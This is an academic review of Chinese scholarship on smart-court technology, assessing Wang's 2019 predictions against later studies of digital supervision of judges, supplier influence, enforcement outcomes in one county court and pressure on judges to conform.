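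Papagianneas found the literature mostly favourable to smart courts, though he gives no count of supporters and critics. Nearly all the scholars agreed that the technology would make courts faster, and many expected it to make them more open. He attributes this support to the fact that Chinese legal scholars often see procedures mainly as a way to help the state reach the outcomes it wants. Software that standardises procedures looks like an improvement on that view, but more doubtful to someone who thinks procedures protect individuals from the state.

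Wang's position fell between those of the enthusiasts and the most alarmed critics. He agreed with the optimists that technology could make outcomes more consistent, but he is the only reviewed author whom Papagianneas cites for a reservation about efficiency. Huang and Sun made arguments similar to his about black boxes and substantive justice. Wang was more moderate than Sun and Ji about authority, because he expected power to shift among judges, not from judges to algorithms.

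Papagianneas took the four reform goals in his review from official policy, partly because scholars discussed these more than other themes, such as access to justice or the equal standing of prosecution and defence. Arguments about defendants' rights, or a list of ethical rules, had no obvious place in this scheme, so their absence from the review is weak evidence that Wang had little to say about them.

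### Liu Yanhong's criticism of legal writing on AI

In the year Wang's article appeared, his Southeast University colleague Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019) attacked much of Chinese legal writing on AI as anti-intellectual in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*. She complained that some scholars stretched the term "AI" to cover ordinary machines, including cash machines, which China had used since 1987. She said others debated problems that did not exist, such as the legal status of Sophia, a robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. She also thought that scholars proposed new laws without regard to existing doctrine. For example, those who wanted to punish robots had not explained how deleting data could hurt or deter a machine that feels nothing.

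Little of this applies to Wang. He wrote about software that courts were already using, and he separated basic digitisation from the analysis of cases. Liu Yanhong cited his 2018 article on the two languages to support her complaint that discussion of court AI was too general. She also shared his distrust of black boxes and warned that developers could write their own prejudices or a company's interests into an algorithm.

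Liu Yanhong argued that AI did not challenge the foundations of law and only required lawyers to apply what they knew to new situations. She compared the court AI of 2019 to earlier office equipment, saying that speech recognition replaced the clerk's typing as typing had replaced handwriting. Wang, by contrast, thought that software that analysed cases could change judging itself.

Her comparison works for transcription. It was already weaker for sentencing tools, which she described as at most an aid to consistency, and it is harder to defend now that programs draft the reasons for a judgment. However, her warning against speculation is a partly valid criticism of Wang's untested prediction about technically skilled judges.

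### Who gained authority

Later work does describe shifts of authority, but towards supervisors and companies more than towards judges who are good with computers.

In 2024, Fan compared the digital court to the panopticon, a prison designed by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Guards in a central tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners cannot tell whether anyone is watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault argued that people in this position start to police themselves. In a digital court, a superior can open a judge's work record at any time without the judge knowing. The software also divides a case into small steps with checks attached. One system in Shanghai has 23 warning points for a single type of check, and the court in Taizhou, Zhejiang, uses 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue alerts.

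People outside the court can also monitor judges. Litigants can ask the court to check the recording of a hearing, the public can watch livestreams, and companies can use published judgments to profile a particular judge. Fan thinks all three put pressure on judges, because outside criticism carries some weight in the assessments that affect their promotion and pay.

Ma had also used the image of a panopticon in 2020, but reached the opposite conclusion. He saw digital courts as a panopticon in reverse, since everyone taking part can see the proceedings and the judge no longer looks down on them from a raised bench. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different relationships. A litigant who watches a hearing online may see more of the court than before, but still cannot see the warning that the court's software sends to the head of the judge's division.

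Fan's account supports Wang's general claim that software can change who holds power in a court. Fan uses policy documents, the courts' own publications and Foucault's theory, but no interviews or observation, so the account is better evidence of what supervisors can see than of how judges react.

Zheng finds that companies outside the court hold some of the new power. A company that maintains a court's systems also handles its data and may run part of its procedure. The Beijing company Huayu had equipped more than 5,000 courtrooms and processed over 20,000 hours of hearing recordings a day. In Hefei, a court and iFlytek set up a joint centre whose staff serve documents, schedule hearings and take transcripts. This fits Wang's view that technical knowledge would gain importance at the expense of legal knowledge, although the people with the technical knowledge work for suppliers.

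To contain them, Zheng proposes "limited participation" (有限参与). Companies would build and repair the systems, but only judges would decide whether a defendant is guilty or a government action is lawful, or develop new rules through their judgments. Companies would have no access to the state's most sensitive data. A judge with a technical problem would go to the court's own technical or equipment office rather than directly to the supplier's engineers. Li Ting (李婷) is closer to Wang's approach in *人工智能时代的司法公正*, calling for ethical rules on AI in the courts and standards for data and algorithms.

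Zheng's limits are easier to apply to engineers than to their software. A court can keep an engineer away from the judge, but the engineer's choices remain in the program that checks the evidence, and that program affects the file before the judge considers guilt. Sending every request through a court office would also give managers more control over the tools, and digital supervision has already strengthened managers' position.

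It is still unknown whether judges who are skilled with the software gain authority over other judges. Researchers could follow one court's judges before and after it introduces a tool, and compare their promotions, how often higher courts overturn them, and how often colleagues ask their advice. Wang's prediction would look doubtful if legal knowledge continued to matter more than skill with the software for all three.

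### A faster court with more complaints

There is better evidence on Wang's warning that officials would treat judicial reform as a technical problem. Zhang spent just over a year, from August 2022, at a court in northern China that the study calls An County, and returned in 2024 and 2025. The county has more than a million people. Zhang observed and interviewed the staff and collected the court's figures for 2015 to 2024. The main computer systems were in place by 2019, and civil cases then moved much faster through the early stages:

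| Average time | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a new case | 3.4 days | 1.1 days | 1.2 days |
| First-instance trial | 78.5 days | 34.5 days | 40.4 days |
| Enforcement | 115.3 days | 66.2 days | 113.5 days |

The reform succeeded by the usual measures. Each trial judge closed 407 cases in 2024, up from 217 in 2019, and higher courts overturned or sent back a smaller share of appealed judgments.

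The difficulties appeared in enforcement, where officers make the losing party pay or comply. Software can freeze a debtor's car in the official register, but someone still has to find the car. As the earlier stages became faster, cases reached these officers sooner and in greater numbers. Zhang also found that trial judges, who were also under pressure, often left out the explanation that might have persuaded the loser to accept the result. In 2022, winners applied for enforcement in 53 per cent of first-instance civil cases, at least twice the share in 2018.

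Higher courts could now follow the county's figures in real time and rank it against its neighbours. To keep their averages down, enforcement officers suspended difficult cases as soon as an online search found no assets. The rules allowed this, but Zhang concluded that a fuller search would have solved some of the cases. Creditors learned to complain to the authorities, and officers sometimes then found the hidden assets quickly. The share of enforcement cases that led to such a complaint rose from about 4 in 1,000 in 2018 to about 61 in 1,000 in 2024. Satisfaction fell in surveys commissioned by the higher court, while the official measures of quality rose.

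This is close to what Wang feared. The software worked, but it did nothing about the shortage of officers for work outside the office, and it made a system of targets more demanding. Zhang also found that the gaps between departments came from the kind of work they did and not from their members' abilities, which bears on Wang's claim about authority. The court had given enforcement its largest share of experienced judges, and they still struggled.

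But the case against the software is weaker than it looks. Zhang finds that enforcement was only 1.5 per cent faster in 2024 than in 2019, but in 2023 it was 43 per cent faster than in 2019, so the result depends heavily on one bad year. Zhang deliberately gives little attention to outside conditions, and debtors may have had less money in 2024. The study covers one court and does not compare it with a similar court that lacked the software. The share of enforcement cases completed in full also rose, from 18 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent in 2024.

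Zhang also criticises Wang's 2018 article on technical obstacles, in which Wang argued that standardised systems fit poorly with the complexity of judicial information and that institutions changed too slowly for the technology. In Zhang's view, Wang, like others, looks for the causes of failure and misses the benefits of the same arrangements. For instance, court rules may restrict a program, but they also give it stable conditions in which to work. The objection is weaker against the 2019 article, in which Wang said that an advantage in one context could become a disadvantage in another.

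### Pressure to conform

Wang's claim about the "inherent attributes" of judging is harder to test, partly because scholars must first agree on what the attributes are. Fan takes one answer from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which is that a judge must ask what purpose a rule serves and reach a decision that fits the principles behind the law. Two theft cases may then deserve different sentences under the same principle, and a judge may sometimes have to depart from the usual outcome. A tool that rewards agreement with earlier results discourages this kind of reasoning, even if every result it suggests is lawful.

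In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, published in March 2026, Luo used fieldwork and document analysis to identify three technologies that are pushing judges towards the same results: compulsory searches for similar cases, warnings about unusual judgments, and programs that draft whole judgments. Luo reports that judges must justify a deviation to the court's leaders before they can proceed, and that some start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. Judges at a court in Jiangsu, Wang's province, described their drafting platform as "multiple-choice justice".

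Luo's account supports Wang more directly than Fan's theory does, because it concerns the order in which judges reason. The judges he describes receive the conclusion first, contrary to the hope in *Human Judges* that predictions would make them argue first. His account also suggests that court leaders have gained authority, since they often decide which cases count as similar.

Luo's article is a short summary that does not give the number of courts he visited or people he interviewed, so it cannot show how common these habits are. Zheng, by contrast, heard from judges who refused to use such systems. Both reports may be accurate, because a judge can easily ignore a bad drafting program but not a warning that also goes to a superior.

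Luo also says that fairness suffers when unusual cases have to fit a template, which agrees with Wang's doubts about substantive justice. He does not compare outcomes. To do that, researchers would need groups of closely matched cases from before and after a court introduced the software. They could then check whether sentences had become more similar, and ask experienced lawyers who did not know the dates whether the remaining differences were justified. The first check would test Wang's view that technology makes judgments more consistent, and the second his view that it adds little to their fairness.

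His claim about black boxes has not been tested in practice either. Fan, Zhang and Luo all study the people who use or supervise the software, not how a Chinese court's algorithm reaches its results.

### Wang's later work

In 2020 Wang wrote in 比较法研究 (*Journal of Comparative Law*) about France's ban on using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions. The ban mainly restricts outsiders who profile judges, whereas the 2019 article dealt with software inside the courts. In 2023 he wrote in 政法论坛 (*Tribune of Political Science and Law*) about systems like ChatGPT.

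The 2021 article that Fan cites is about China's experience with smart courts and how to improve them. Fan cites it when discussing "silent management" (静默化管理). Under this approach, the software stays in the background while a judge follows the expected steps, and it intervenes only if the judge breaks a rule or seems likely to. Judges may welcome fewer interruptions, but Fan argues that the silence also keeps them aware that a supervisor could step in at any moment.

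The choice of topic suggests that, as in 2019, Wang wanted to improve smart courts rather than abandon them. His subjects clearly changed, but it is less clear whether he changed his mind about any of the risks or still expected technically skilled judges to gain authority.

His university has meanwhile built its own language model, "Law Balance", which was released at the 2024 conference where Wang chaired the opening ceremony. The model looks up legal material before it answers and works through problems in steps. Southeast University School of Law says that a team trained it on selected cases, legal texts and scholarship, and used feedback from experts to improve its reasoning. The school's description does not name the team's members, so it is unknown whether Wang took part.

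Anyone can download the model, so researchers can test it in a way they cannot test a system that a court keeps to itself. They could give it the same theft case twice, once with a local defendant and once with a migrant, and see whether the suggested sentence changes. If the sentences differed, they would have found a bias, but they would still have to work out where in the training it came from.
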